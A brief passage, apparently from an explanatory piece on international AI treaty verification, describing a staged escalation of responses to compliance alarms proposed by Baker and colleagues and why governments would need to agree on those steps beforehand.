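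The Verifier can also respond to alarms in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspect machines and, finally, partial penalties. One alarm would justify asking for an explanation, and a second from an unrelated layer would justify a visit. The two governments would have to agree on these steps before signing. Otherwise a Prover could dismiss every alarm as a malfunction, and a nervous Verifier could respond to a real malfunction as if it were cheating.
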